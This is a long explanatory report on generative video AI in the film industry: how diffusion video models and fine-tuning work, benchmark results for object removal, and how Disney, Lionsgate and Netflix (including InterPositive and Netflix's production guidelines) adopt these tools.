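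Unlike Disney and Universal, Amazon sells cloud computing and owns part of Luma, so it can make money when other studios adopt AI, even if its own films gain nothing. Its openness to AI is therefore weak evidence that AI is a good choice for a company that makes most of its money from films and characters.

### Why the majors were cautious

Copyright is probably the biggest reason. A studio needs to be sure it owns what it releases, and many AI companies trained their models on material copied from the web without permission. In TheWrap's *The Great Pivot*, Rachel Joy-Victor, co-founder of the AI studio FBRC AI, says models trained on licensed material have been crucial to Hollywood's acceptance of AI. One of her examples is Firefly, which Adobe trained on images from its own stock library. Joy-Victor's business depends on studios accepting AI, but her explanation fits Disney's choice of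 partner.

Uncertainty about who owns an AI-generated shot is a problem for every studio, but it is worse for the owner of a famous character. For A24, the damage might be limited to one film. Disney uses the same characters in sequels, toys and theme parks for decades, so a mistake about ownership could affect all of those uses.

The majors also have more to lose from a public quarrel over AI. In January, more than 700 actors and other creative people backed the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign. Quartz describes a furious reaction online when the actress Natasha Lyonne announced an "ethical" film made partly with AI, and A24 had similar trouble in June. A company that sells to families worldwide therefore has good reason to use AI first for theme-park sketches.

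Large groups also have less need to announce their AI work. Netflix and A24 attracted attention because they made deals with outside companies, whereas Disney can hire researchers at Pixar and Industrial Light & Magic without a press release. Anyone who counts deals will therefore tend to underestimate what Disney is doing.

Disney's work with Firefly Foundry became public almost two years after Lionsgate's similar training deal with Runway. But Disney was quick to license its characters to the public. Its agreement with OpenAI, which would have let fans make videos with those characters, came six months before Lionsgate and Runway announced their AI-generated shorts.

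Valuable characters give a studio reason to avoid models of doubtful origin, but they also make a private, licensed model more useful. If a model draws Elsa correctly, Disney can use it for films, parks, cruise ships and merchandise, while A24 might need a character for only one film. Suppliers now offer private, licensed models, and Disney has more to gain from them than most studios. The same should be true of Universal and Warner Bros., so their caution may not last much longer.

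## How a video model makes or changes a shot

Most current video models make a shot by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps, a method called diffusion. Runway's and Google's models work this way, but the companies keep many of the details private. The clearest descriptions come from developers who let anyone download their models, such as Alibaba and Tencent.

### Compressing the footage

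A digital frame is a grid of dots called pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A frame of 1280×720 pixels holds about 2.8 million numbers, so five seconds of video at 24 frames a second, or 120 frames, holds about 332 million. Most of these numbers are nearly redundant, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike and so do consecutive frames.

A program called an autoencoder takes advantage of this. Its encoder compresses the video into a smaller set of numbers called a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into video. Developers train the two together until the output closely matches the original video.

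If the encoder reduces height and width by a factor of 8 and length by a factor of 4, the shot becomes a grid of 160×90 positions over 30 moments. Each position stands for a block of pixels, so it needs more than three numbers. A common choice is 16 numbers, which developers call channels. The total is 160 × 90 × 30 × 16, or about 6.9 million numbers, one forty-eighth of the original.

*Wan* (2025), the technical paper on Alibaba's model, and *HunyuanVideo* (2024), the one on Tencent's, both give these ratios. Wan's encoder doesn't compress the first frame in time, which lets it handle still pictures too. A clip of 121 frames therefore becomes 31 moments and about 7.1 million numbers. Some models compress more. Wan2.2 and MiniMax-H3, the two models that *LiveVAE* (2026) starts from, shrink each side of the frame by a factor of 16.

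The decoder can't restore everything, and it is likely to lose fine texture and small lettering. But a more faithful autoencoder doesn't always lead to better new video. In *GRACE* (2026), one version restored existing clips more accurately than the one it was compared with, but scored lower when used to generate new ones. A latent that preserves more detail may be harder for the generating model to learn.

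### Learning to remove noise

The generating model is separate from the autoencoder and much larger. In Wan, the autoencoder has 127 million adjustable numbers and the bigger generating model has 14 billion.

In training, the software takes a real clip, compresses it and mixes it with random noise:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The model sees the mixture and a text description of the clip, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

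L = E ‖ u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

- x₁ is the compressed clip, and x₀ is random noise of the same size.
- t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 it is all noise, and at 1 it is the clean clip.
- xₜ is the mixture itself.
- c is the text description, converted into numbers.
- θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, which training changes.
- u is the model's prediction, and x₁ − x₀ is the right answer.
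- ‖ ‖² means squaring the error at every position and adding up the results.
- E means taking the average over many clips, descriptions, noise samples and values of t.
- L, the loss, is the resulting average error.

Suppose one number in the latent has a true value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the model predicts 1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts θ slightly to reduce it. A model can only learn to predict well by learning regularities in real footage, for example that a dark smear under a walking figure is probably a shadow.

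A video model also depends on the captions paired with its training clips. Captions on the web are often too short to be useful, so Wan's developers trained another model to write fuller ones and gave it extra training on camera angles and movement. A video model trained without the words "slow pan left" beside a matching clip would be unlikely to follow that instruction.

### Generating a shot

To make a new shot, the software starts with pure noise and moves it a small step in the direction the model predicts. It then repeats this with the slightly cleaner result. *DualEraser* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for erasing objects from video, uses 40 steps. At the end, the decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

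The model works in small steps because one big step would produce something like a blur. Thousands of different shots fit the words "a woman opens a door", and training pushes the model to predict something close to their average. Each small step rules out some of these shots, so the next prediction can be more specific. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones add texture. Wan2.2 uses a different network for each of these two phases.

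The text influences every step, and the user can often adjust how strongly. Developers leave out the description for some training examples so that the model also learns to predict without one. During generation, the software makes predictions with and without the description and exaggerates the difference between them. Choosing how much to exaggerate it is partly guesswork, and Chen and colleagues found that the best settings for one set of test clips were not the best for another.

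Pictures and footage can guide the process too. If a user supplies a still image as the first frame, the model generates what happens next. If the user supplies a whole clip, the model can use it as a guide at every step, so the user can edit footage a crew has already shot.

### Changing filmed footage

The simplest edit uses a mask, a black-and-white video that marks the area to change. Older software blanks out that area and has the model fill the hole to match its surroundings. This works for removing a microphone that dips into the frame in front of a plain wall. Removing a person is harder because their shadow on the floor lies outside the mask, and once the software has blanked out the person, nothing in the input connects the shadow to them.

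*ROSE* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives its model the complete footage, with the object still in it, along with the mask. The model can then relate the object to its shadow or reflection before removing both. The results are scored in decibels by how closely the edited video matches a version without the object, and each 3-decibel increase cuts the squared error by about half. Supplying the complete footage raised the average score from 27.3 to 30.8. For objects with a mirror image, the score rose from 22.6 to 28.5, which cuts the squared error to about a quarter.

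Training such a model requires pairs of videos that are identical except for the object, but nobody can film the same moment twice. Miao and colleagues made 16,678 pairs in a game engine, where they could switch an object off and render the scene again. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EffectErase*, built 60,000 pairs from computer-made scenes and real ones filmed from a tripod with and without the object. They also trained their model to insert an object and add a suitable shadow.

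Replacing a background reverses the mask, so the actor stays and the model fills in everything else. But the actor still has the lighting of the original location. Someone filmed under office lighting will look wrong on a beach at sunset, even if the beach itself is convincing.

The shot then needs relighting, which changes nearly every pixel, so a mask doesn't help much. The model has to follow the shapes and movement in the footage while generating new brightness and colour everywhere. Removing a lamp is a smaller version of the same problem, because the room has to get darker too. On such clips, Miao and colleagues' method scored 30.1 decibels, against 23.4 for ProPainter, an older mask-and-fill method. Changing the light on a moving face is surely harder than dimming a room.

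### How well object removal works

In *From Understanding to Erasing* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues compared their system with 13 earlier ones. Three of their test sets include correct answers to measure the results against: 60 computer-made clips from Miao's team, 40 clips they filmed themselves, and 43 clips of both kinds from Fu's team. A fourth set, of 195 internet videos, has no correct answers, so 50 people rated the results from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the scores, including those of SVOR, which viewers rated second best.

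| System | Computer-made clips (decibels) | Filmed clips (decibels) | Mixed clips (decibels) | Viewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPainter | 25.3 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Miao and colleagues | 31.1 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 2.7 |
| Fu and colleagues | 26.9 | 27.2 | 22.3 | 2.9 |
| SVOR | 31.9 | 27.2 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 32.3 | 28.1 | 23.9 | 4.0 |

Miao's system beats ProPainter by almost 6 decibels on computer-made clips, the kind it trained on, but by only about 1 decibel on filmed clips, which is the result film studios care about.

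The figures also vary between papers, even for the same system. Fu and colleagues reported 32.2 decibels for their own system on the computer-made clips, while Liu's team measured 26.9 for it and Chen's team 27.0. The reason is unclear, but settings can make a large difference. When Chen's team changed only the text prompt, the same system's score fell by 6 decibels. It is safer to compare systems within one paper than across papers, though a paper's own system nearly always scores best.

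A higher score may not mean a better edit. Chen and colleagues found that longer training raised one model's score on the computer-made clips from 30.4 to 32.9 decibels, but the share of its edits of internet videos that experts accepted fell from 50% to 43%. The model was apparently getting better at copying backgrounds exactly and worse at recognizing what to remove. To fix this, the researchers trained two models, one to preserve the background and one to erase. The experts accepted 59% of the finished system's edits, a higher share than for any rival tested. An effects artist using it would save a lot of time but would still have to check every shot and redo many.

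These systems also have trouble with the physical consequences of removing an object. Liu's and Chen's teams both describe removing a basketball player and finding that the ball kept moving as if someone were still playing with it. Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (2026), at Netflix and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, worked on this problem in *VOID*. The user clicks on an object, and a second AI model that can interpret images identifies what else its removal would affect. The system then builds a mask with four values instead of two, marking what to remove, what to keep, what else will change, and where the object overlaps something that will change.

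The video model generates the new motion from this mask. Objects sometimes bend or stretch, so the system can run a second time, using the motion from the first run to keep their shapes steady. The researchers trained it on about 6,400 pairs of simulated scenes, including collisions and people handling objects. It also worked in some situations that were not in the training data, such as making a balloon float up after removing the person holding it.

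Motamed and colleagues tested their system on 75 real videos. They showed 25 people five examples each, comparing results from seven systems, and the viewers chose their system's version 64.8% of the time. Runway's Aleph, a commercial editing system, came second with 18.4%. The test was small, with only 125 choices, and the system's own developers ran it, focusing on the problem they had set out to solve. An AI judge gave Runway slightly higher marks for sharpness and steadiness, so Runway's main weakness seems to have been how it handled physics rather than image quality. The researchers say their own clips last only a few seconds, the resolution could be better, and unusual camera angles and extreme close-ups still cause trouble.

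### Where the technique falls short in film work

**Resolution.** Fu and colleagues trained at 832×480 pixels, and a 4K cinema frame has about 22 times as many pixels. The computation needed rises faster than the number of pixels because the model compares every part of the shot with every other part. Wan divides a 121-frame clip at 1280×720 into 111,600 parts. A clip of the same length with frames three times as wide and high would need nine times as many parts and 81 times as many comparisons.

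Heavier compression reduces this computation. Autoencoders can already handle large frames, and the tests in *LiveVAE* go up to 2160 lines, the height of a 4K picture. A production can also generate a small picture and enlarge it with other software, which has to invent the missing detail. This may be acceptable for a distant hillside, but is much less likely to be acceptable for a close-up of an actor's face.

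**Colour depth.** Professional cameras record a wide range of brightness, so a colourist can darken a shot and reveal clouds outside a window that had looked pure white. Most video models learned from web video, which stores each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. Korem, Oumoumad and colleagues (2026) note in *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* that a sheet of paper and the sun can both be stored as 255. If a colourist darkens that footage, the window turns grey and no clouds appear.

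Korem and several of the other researchers work at Lightricks, which makes the LTX video models. The team's remedy is to convert brightness to a scale on which every doubling of the light adds the same amount, so that values up to about 223 times as bright as white paper fit into the range the existing autoencoder expects. They then trained an add-on for the model using only about 300 computer-made clips and eight hours on one graphics processor. With the add-on, the model produces 16-bit files of the kind that effects artists use.

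On 50 clips from professional ARRI cameras, Korem and colleagues' method scored 29.8 decibels on a measure adjusted for human eyesight, compared with 24.3 for the best rival. *Generating HDR Video from SDR Video* (2026) describes another method, which generates the shot at several exposures and merges them, much as photographers do.

Colour depth therefore looks close to solved, although Korem's team tested only at 1280×720. The model still invents the detail in bright areas. This hardly matters in a generated shot, which never had real clouds, but a director who filmed a particular sky may want the clouds that were actually there.

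The prompt "a woman crosses the room" doesn't specify her path or speed. Dragging her across the picture with a mouse is more precise but still ambiguous, because the same line on a flat screen could mean walking sideways or walking towards the camera. *Generative Cinematographer* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a method that turns a single picture into a rough 3D scene. An artist then sets the camera's path and moves parts of the scene in 3D software such as Blender. The program converts these movements into coloured maps that guide a version of the video model Wan.

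This is much closer to the way effects artists already work. It's still approximate, because each selected part moves as a rigid piece, so a bending arm has to be selected as several parts. Zhang and colleagues also trained at a low resolution, 832×480 pixels.

**Consistency between shots.** Wan's developers give 81 frames as a typical length at 1280×720, which is less than three and a half seconds at cinema's 24 frames per second. Many film shots are no longer than that, so keeping details consistent across a cut is the bigger problem. The model generates each shot from new noise, and unless the user supplies something from the previous shot, it has no information about which jacket the character was wearing. Reference pictures and fine-tuning on the production's own footage help, but neither guarantees that small details such as buttons will match. A production that films its actors and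 generates only their surroundings avoids the most serious mismatches, because the faces and costumes are real.

A video model run again with the same settings and starting noise should produce practically the same shot. But directors usually want something changed, such as a door opening more slowly. Changing the prompt changes the model's prediction at every step, so the wallpaper may change along with the door. A mask is the best way to prevent this, because it confines the change to one area. Even then, the decoder rebuilds the entire frame, so an artist may need to paste the original pixels back around the edit.

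Correcting a shot later also requires the same version of the model. A studio can keep its own copy of a downloadable model like Wan until the film is finished, which was not possible with Sora.

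## Training a model on a studio's own footage

A prompt can't describe a half-finished film precisely enough for a video model to match it. The prompt "torchlit battlefield" might produce a battlefield with the wrong helmets and fog. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the film's own footage, helps it match the film. Outsiders usually can't use the resulting model.

The most obvious reason to train a model on a studio's own footage is to match a film's look, and fine-tuning does help with that. A private model also suits a studio that worries about leaks. Studios may also hope to avoid the copyright disputes that surround models trained on the web, but fine-tuning helps much less with this, because the underlying model has usually already been trained on other people's footage.

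### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning applies the original training procedure to a model that can already make video, using only clips from one film, studio or artist. After a few hours, the model starts to produce costumes and colours like those in the clips. If it trains too long on a small set of clips, it may copy them instead of picking up their style.

The simplest method is to change every number in the model during training. Wan has 14 billion of them, so at two bytes per number, each film would need its own copy of about 28 gigabytes. Training takes several times more memory than that, because the software must also track how each number is changing.

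Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small add-on. Models of this kind keep most of their numbers in large tables called weight matrices. Each matrix takes a list of numbers describing part of the shot and turns it into another list. Low-rank adaptation changes a matrix like this:

W = W₀ + BA

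- W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. Training doesn't change it.
- B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only these two.
- r, the rank, is a small number that the developer chooses.
- W is the adapted matrix, which the model uses in place of W₀.

Suppose W₀ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. Training therefore changes 131,072 numbers, one for every 128 in the original.

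This limits what the add-on can do, because A condenses the 4096 incoming numbers to 16, and B can use only those 16 to adjust the output. That is probably enough for learning that the nights in a film are orange, but it seems a poor way to teach a model how knees bend. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model needs only fairly simple changes, and their tests on language models supported this. When they trained an add-on of 4.7 million numbers for a model with 1.5 billion, the model averaged 91.3 on a set of language tests, compared with 91.1 when they retrained the whole model.

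The add-ons also take up little storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a large text model, would take up about 35 terabytes as full copies but only 354 gigabytes as one original with a hundred add-ons. A studio could keep one base model and a small file for each film. Each file works only with the base model it was trained on, because BA is a correction to W₀. If the studio switches to a better base model, it has to train its add-ons again.

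### Forty clips from *El Turco*

The Turkish production company Ay Yapım tried low-rank adaptation on its historical television film *El Turco*. *Fine-Tuning Open Video Generators for Cinematic Scene Synthesis* (Çatay, Bin Vedat and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The team picked about 40 short clips, from palace interiors to foggy battlefields, and captioned each with details such as lighting and depth of field. They then trained a rank-8 add-on for Wan, which took 3 hours and 12 minutes on one graphics processor. The adapted model needed about three minutes to make four seconds of video.

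Without the add-on, Wan tended to produce generic medieval scenes with inconsistent lighting and modern details in the costumes. With it, the chainmail, helmets and torchlight looked much more like the film's. Experts rated the results 1.2 points closer to real production footage on a 5-point scale, a large improvement for three hours of training, although the study was small and the model's own developers ran it. Wan still made errors with galloping cavalry and extreme close-ups of faces, probably because the training clips contained few of them.

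The paper gives conflicting figures for the amount of footage. It describes forty clips of two to five seconds, which would total at most 3 minutes and 20 seconds, but it also gives a total of about 16 minutes. Either amount is tiny compared with a studio's archive.

### InterPositive's two stages

InterPositive began by filming its own training material on a soundstage, and Affleck's team ran the shoot like a full production. This presumably let the team record which lens and lighting produced each shot, information that web video almost never includes. In his statement for Netflix, Affleck describes "deliberately smaller datasets and models" that focus on filmmaking techniques rather than performances.

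In the second stage, the filmmakers on each production feed their dailies into the model to create what TheWrap calls a "mini-model" for that film or show. "You are building a model from your own material," Affleck says in an interview quoted by Jon Peddie Research. The filmmakers can then use the mini-model to remove stunt wires, reframe a shot or create a shot that the crew missed. It can't do much for pre-production because there is no footage to train it on until filming starts.

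Affleck's distinction between techniques and performances seems to hold only for the first stage. Dailies are full of performances, and he told Netflix's interviewer that the tool works "because it's trained on the character that the actor has already built". Training on performances is hard to avoid, because if the crew forgot to film an actor turning towards a door, the new shot has to look like that actor in that role.

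Affleck doesn't name the fine-tuning method. It may be low-rank adaptation, which would suit the job because each production would get its own small file, but this is a guess. The product was unfinished when Netflix bought it. Elizabeth Stone told TheWrap that it was not yet "a fully complete and ready to go tool for every production".

### The patent on describing shots

The best technical evidence about InterPositive comes from its patents. In December 2025 the company received US patent 12,511,904 B1, which lists Affleck as the inventor. Stephen Follows (2026) went through all 68 pages in *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company actually do?* The patent covers a way of training a captioner, a model that writes descriptions of footage.

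InterPositive's captioner is meant to describe how the crew filmed a shot as well as what it shows, which an ordinary captioner might describe as "a woman stands in a street". A short lens close to the woman takes in a lot of the street, while a long lens farther away makes the buildings seem to stand right behind her. The captioner also learns to recognize depth of field (how much of the picture is sharp) and the camera's angle and movement. Occlusion (one object partly hiding another) and parallax (nearby things shifting faster than distant ones as the camera moves) help it work out how the scene is arranged in space.

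Training starts with a large collection of clips, each with a description. The system extracts frames and converts them into a form the model can process. It then pairs each frame with labels for features such as focal length, camera movement and distance from the subject. The captioner learns from many such pairs how to label new footage.

This is useful because a video model needs good captions to learn to follow instructions about the camera. Çatay's team needed captions for only 40 clips, but captioning weeks of dailies by hand would be tedious. If an automatic captioner did it, an editor could ask for a missing shot with a particular lens and a slow push towards the actor, and have a fair chance of getting it. The patent therefore fits Affleck's claim that the software uses the vocabulary of cinematographers.

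The patent reveals less about the product Netflix bought. A captioner only describes footage, so removing a wire or creating a missing shot takes other software. Companies also patent inventions they never use. The patent is not evidence that Netflix's tools include this captioner, or that the captioner labels shots accurately.

A related application comes closer to the two-stage method. The patent office's ruling on it, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data*, describes training on annotated "raw daily footage" and computer-generated data. The application also covers camera settings, lighting setups and lidar scans, which measure distances with laser light. The examiner rejected it, finding that earlier work made the idea obvious, but Netflix, which now owns the application, can still contest the decision.

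The same application describes updating models with feedback from real productions. If Netflix did that with a shared model, one director's film could help improve a tool that other directors use. There is no evidence that Netflix does this, but a director might reasonably ask whether it does before handing over the dailies.

Affleck's filings are also partly sales pitches. One from 2024 forecasts large savings and discusses recruiting "ambassadors" to make directors more comfortable with AI, according to The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks about "cutting costs"*.

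### Lionsgate's custom model

In 2024, Runway agreed to build a custom model from Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 titles. Runway's Cristóbal Valenzuela told Meyer that individual creators and perhaps other studios could one day use the model, much as they might rent a physical studio.

Lionsgate first planned to use AI for storyboards and explosions, but its ambitions soon went well beyond that. In 2025 Michael Burns told *New York* magazine's Vulture that he could use AI to turn one of the studio's action franchises into an anime movie in three hours.

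A year after the deal, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported that the project had hit problems. Two people familiar with it said a single custom model based on Lionsgate's catalogue couldn't support projects on that scale. One of them said, "The Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model," and added that Disney's was too small as well.

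The rights were also complicated, because a studio can own a film without having permission to use everything in it for any purpose. Ray Seilie, a lawyer, told TheWrap that each production has various rights holders, and that matters get "very thorny" once software can make an actor say something they never said. Keanu Reeves, for example, might object to a model learning his face from *John Wick*. Burns had acknowledged to Vulture that he would have to pay the actors and other rights participants for an anime version, according to Gizmodo's *Lionsgate Is Finding Out It’s Really Hard to Make Movies With AI*.

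It is unclear who else would have to be paid, and checking the contracts for 20,000 titles would be slow. Most of those contracts were presumably written before anyone thought about AI training. Courts are still deciding how far copyright law lets a company train on films without permission.

Lionsgate denied that its plans had gone wrong. A spokesman told TheWrap that the Runway deal wasn't exclusive and that the studio was pursuing AI on "several fronts as planned". Peter Wilkes, its communications chief, told Gizmodo that the partnership was "progressing according to plan" and that Lionsgate had already used AI on multiple films and series. Neither man said whether anyone was using the custom model. Runway didn't respond to either outlet.

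Lionsgate took a stake in Runway the following June, which suggests that the two companies were still on good terms. But Lionsgate may have been happy with Runway's ordinary tools and quietly given up on the custom one.

### How much footage is enough

Ay Yapım got useful results from 40 clips, yet the people who spoke to TheWrap said 20,000 titles could be too few. The most likely explanation is that they had a much harder task in mind than matching the look of a film.

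If the average Lionsgate title runs for 90 minutes, the library holds about 30,000 hours. *SceneScribe-1M* (2026), a research project, drew on three public video collections of 167,000, 172,000 and 760,000 hours. Lionsgate's library would be less than a fifth the size of the smallest. An AI expert told TheWrap that a model needs as much data as possible to get muscles, physics and lighting right in every kind of shot. By that standard, Lionsgate's library is too small to train a base model from scratch, and any other studio's probably is too.

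But Runway planned to fine-tune its existing models rather than train one from scratch, according to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The library was enormous for that purpose. If anything it was too varied, since *Twilight* and *John Wick* have little in common visually and a filmmaker usually wants to match one film. Fine-tuning also can't be relied on to add abilities that the base model lacks, such as keeping a character consistent for 90 minutes, so Burns's anime would have needed a much better base model.

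Narrower jobs can need very little material. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* describes teaching the company's models an animated film's visual style from "just a few example images". For *Dune: Part Two*, the production team used 280 existing shots to train a model that picks out characters' eyes for effects work. Of the film's 1,000 eye shots, 40% needed no further touch-ups, according to Foundry's *The untapped potential of ML in VFX*. Foundry sells the software, but its figure is believable partly because it implies that the other 600 shots did need more work.

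InterPositive should have plenty of footage for its second stage. A six-week shoot that produced three hours of footage each working day would yield about 90 hours, hundreds of times more than Ay Yapım used. It is more doubtful whether InterPositive has enough for the first stage. Even if the team had filmed eight hours of usable footage every working day for three years, it would have only about 6,000 hours, less than 4% of the smallest public collection mentioned above.

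That would be far too little data for a general-purpose rival to Runway. It might be enough for repairing shots, because the original footage already supplies the face, the set and most of the movement. Computer-generated training data, which the rejected application describes, could also make up some of the shortage. Without published test results, it's hard to tell whether InterPositive's base model is good enough.

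### Whose work is in the base model

Lionsgate's custom model would have relied largely on other people's work. TheWrap describes it as a variant of Runway's core model, so the dispute over Runway's alleged use of YouTube videos could have affected it too. Training on Lionsgate's films would not remove what the core model had already learned. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the core model's original weights, W₀, unchanged, though Runway may have used another method.

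Ay Yapım's model has the same weakness. Çatay and colleagues say that open video models in general learned mainly from short web videos. The team also relied on fair use for its clips from *El Turco*, even though several of its members worked for the company that made the film.

InterPositive said it used no public or copy-protected material to train its model, according to TheWrap. If that applies to the whole model, the base was trained on nobody else's films. But a company can also fine-tune an existing model on original soundstage footage and truthfully say that all its own training material was original. Affleck calls the result "our first model" without specifying whether the team built it from scratch. A few thousand hours of footage would be unusually little for a base model, so it is worth asking Netflix whether the team started from an existing one.

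A studio that wants a base model with less legal risk can also choose one whose developer paid for the training footage. The AI studio Asteria and its partner Moonvalley make a video model called Marey, which was trained only on licensed data, according to The Cinematography Podcast's *Bryn Mooser and Paul Trillo of Asteria on AI in filmmaking* (2025). Adobe similarly promises that the private models it builds through Firefly Foundry are commercially safe. The drawback is probably lower quality, because a developer that pays for all its footage can afford less of it.

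## How Netflix uses the tools on its productions

InterPositive has probably done very little of the AI work on Netflix's films and series so far. Lazzaro (2026) reported in *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* that Netflix offers filmmakers a selection of mostly third-party tools. Ritwik Kumar, the company's vice president of AI strategy, says Netflix doesn't require anyone to use AI or any particular program. If none of the available tools can do what a filmmaker wants, Kumar's teams help build one that can.

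Netflix has named only a few of the productions that used the tools. These examples cover the work fairly well from the first design ideas to the finished effects, but they don't cover the last steps before release.

### From costume ideas to finished shots

Before filming began, the producers of *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Spanish series, used AI to explore options for the wardrobe and sets, according to Cartoon Brew (2025), an animation trade site. A designer could, for example, generate one room in twenty colour schemes and show the director the best few the same afternoon. Errors do little harm at this stage because the crew still has to make the real costumes and sets.

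The finished version of *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series released in April 2025, includes a scene of a building collapsing that was made with a text-to-video generator. Netflix had previously used such generators only to visualize scenes and plan shots, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix is going whole hog on gen AI* (2025). Effects artists would normally build a digital model of the building, simulate its collapse, and add dust and debris. Netflix said the AI version took a tenth of the time, which made the scene affordable for a series of that size. A collapse also suits the technology because viewers don't know where each brick should land and the building doesn't have to reappear intact in the next shot.

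Netflix Japan announced AI-generated backgrounds for *Dog and Boy*, an animated short, in January 2023, blaming a shortage of workers in the anime industry. Cartoon Brew points out that this came before *El Eternauta*, which press reports often described as Netflix's first use of generative AI in an original production. The *Dog and Boy* backgrounds were still images, so *El Eternauta* could be the first Netflix title with generated video in its final cut.

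In *Happy Gilmore 2*, a comedy from the same year, Netflix used AI and its own volumetric capture system to help make faces look younger in the opening flashback. In volumetric capture, many cameras film an actor from different sides at once, and software combines the pictures into a moving 3D record. This should help keep the younger face in place as the actor's head turns. Viewers notice mistakes in a face more easily than in a collapsing building, and many of them remember the star from the first film in 1996.

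The newest examples are in Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published on 16 July. It names *Glory*, an Indian thriller about boxers and revenge, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, a Brazilian series, and *The American Experiment*, a US documentary series about the American Revolution. These productions used generative AI to help create larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots, the wide views that show where a scene takes place. The letter doesn't specify which sequences belong to which title, though the battles are presumably from *The American Experiment*.

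*The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which Ted Sarandos says cost half as much as the alternatives. TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* (2026) includes a still of an actor playing George Washington on a balcony above a packed colonial street. It isn't clear how much of the crowd is real, but filling the street with extras in period costume would be expensive for a documentary.

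There is much less evidence about editing, colour and delivery, the stage at which a production hands over its finished files. Netflix claims in its letter that partners use generative AI through to delivery. At the Busan film festival in October, Sung Q Lee, who oversees production for Netflix in the Asia-Pacific region, included editing in his list of the uses of AI. Neither the letter nor his list includes an example from a named title.

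InterPositive's software can adjust colours, so it might eventually provide one. The director David Fincher has reportedly used it on a film, but it is hard to judge how well the software works without knowing which shots it changed.

### Eyeline

Eyeline is Netflix's in-house effects and research unit. In 2025, Netflix merged Eyeline with Scanline, an effects company it had agreed to buy in 2021. Eyeline also worked on the collapse in *El Eternauta*.

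Combining the two makes sense because researchers quickly learn what is wrong with a method when an effects artist has to finish a shot with it.

Eyeline and InterPositive can both alter footage after the shoot, but they seem to differ mainly in who does the work. Eyeline's effects artists can take on a difficult sequence, while Affleck designed InterPositive's tools for a production's own filmmakers. A director may need only InterPositive's tools to remove a wire, but will probably still need specialists to make an actor thirty years younger.

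### What "roughly 300 titles" means

Netflix says in its July letter that in 2026 "GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles". It doesn't define "used", so a series whose costume designer generated one sketch could count the same as *The American Experiment*, with its 17 minutes of footage.

Netflix presumably gets the figure from its productions, because it has asked them since 2025 to report any intended use of generative AI. If so, the count probably includes many minor uses, and it would leave out any that a production or an effects supplier failed to report.

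Several news reports say that most of the work was in post-production, including Lang's *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (2026) and Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026), which refers to "the bulk of it". The letter says only that post-production had "the largest concentration of work", which could be well under half if the work is spread over several stages. This share of the work also doesn't show how many of the 300 titles have AI-generated material on screen.

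The period is also in some doubt. According to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026), Lee told the Busan audience that about 300 titles had used AI in the past few years. The letter is the better source because it is Netflix's formal statement to investors, while The A.V. Club was summarizing another publication's report. Lee may have been repeating the July number. If the letter is right, the total for 2026 must have been higher than 300 by the time he spoke.

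Netflix gave no total and didn't say in its letter whether all 300 titles had been released, so their share of its output is uncertain. Suppose it releases 800 titles of its own a year. About 430 would have come out by mid-July, and 300 would be roughly 70% of those. If the 300 also include titles still in planning, filming or editing, the total might be 1,500, and the share would be 20%.

These totals are only illustrative, but the share is large under either assumption. Netflix has moved beyond experimenting with generative AI, even if many of its uses are trivial.

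### The rules for production partners

Netflix published written guidance on generative AI in August 2025, about a month after Sarandos revealed the *El Eternauta* scene. It applies to filmmakers, production companies and their suppliers. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes its five principles:

- The results don't copy recognizable features of material the production doesn't own.
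- The tools don't store, reuse or train on the production's data.
- The tools run in a secure business version where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished programme.
- AI doesn't replace or generate performances, or work covered by a union, without consent.

A production that can answer "yes" to all five may only need to tell its contact at Netflix. If any answer is "no" or "unsure", it must ask for guidance and may need written approval. MediaNews4U's *Netflix Unveils Global Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Productions* (2025) gives more detail about performers. The main rules are roughly as follows.

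| Use of AI | What the production has to do |
|---|---|
| Mood boards, concept sketches and test images | Tell Netflix |
| Signs, posters or props that appear on screen | Tell Netflix early, and possibly get approval |
| Main characters, or visuals and settings central to the story | Get written approval |
| Putting scripts, unreleased footage or cast details into an AI tool | Get explicit approval |
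| Training a model on another artist's work | Get legal clearance |
| Continuity fixes, cosmetic touch-ups and clearer sound | Treat it as normal post-production |
| A digital replica of a performer | Get the performer's documented consent, with a few exceptions |
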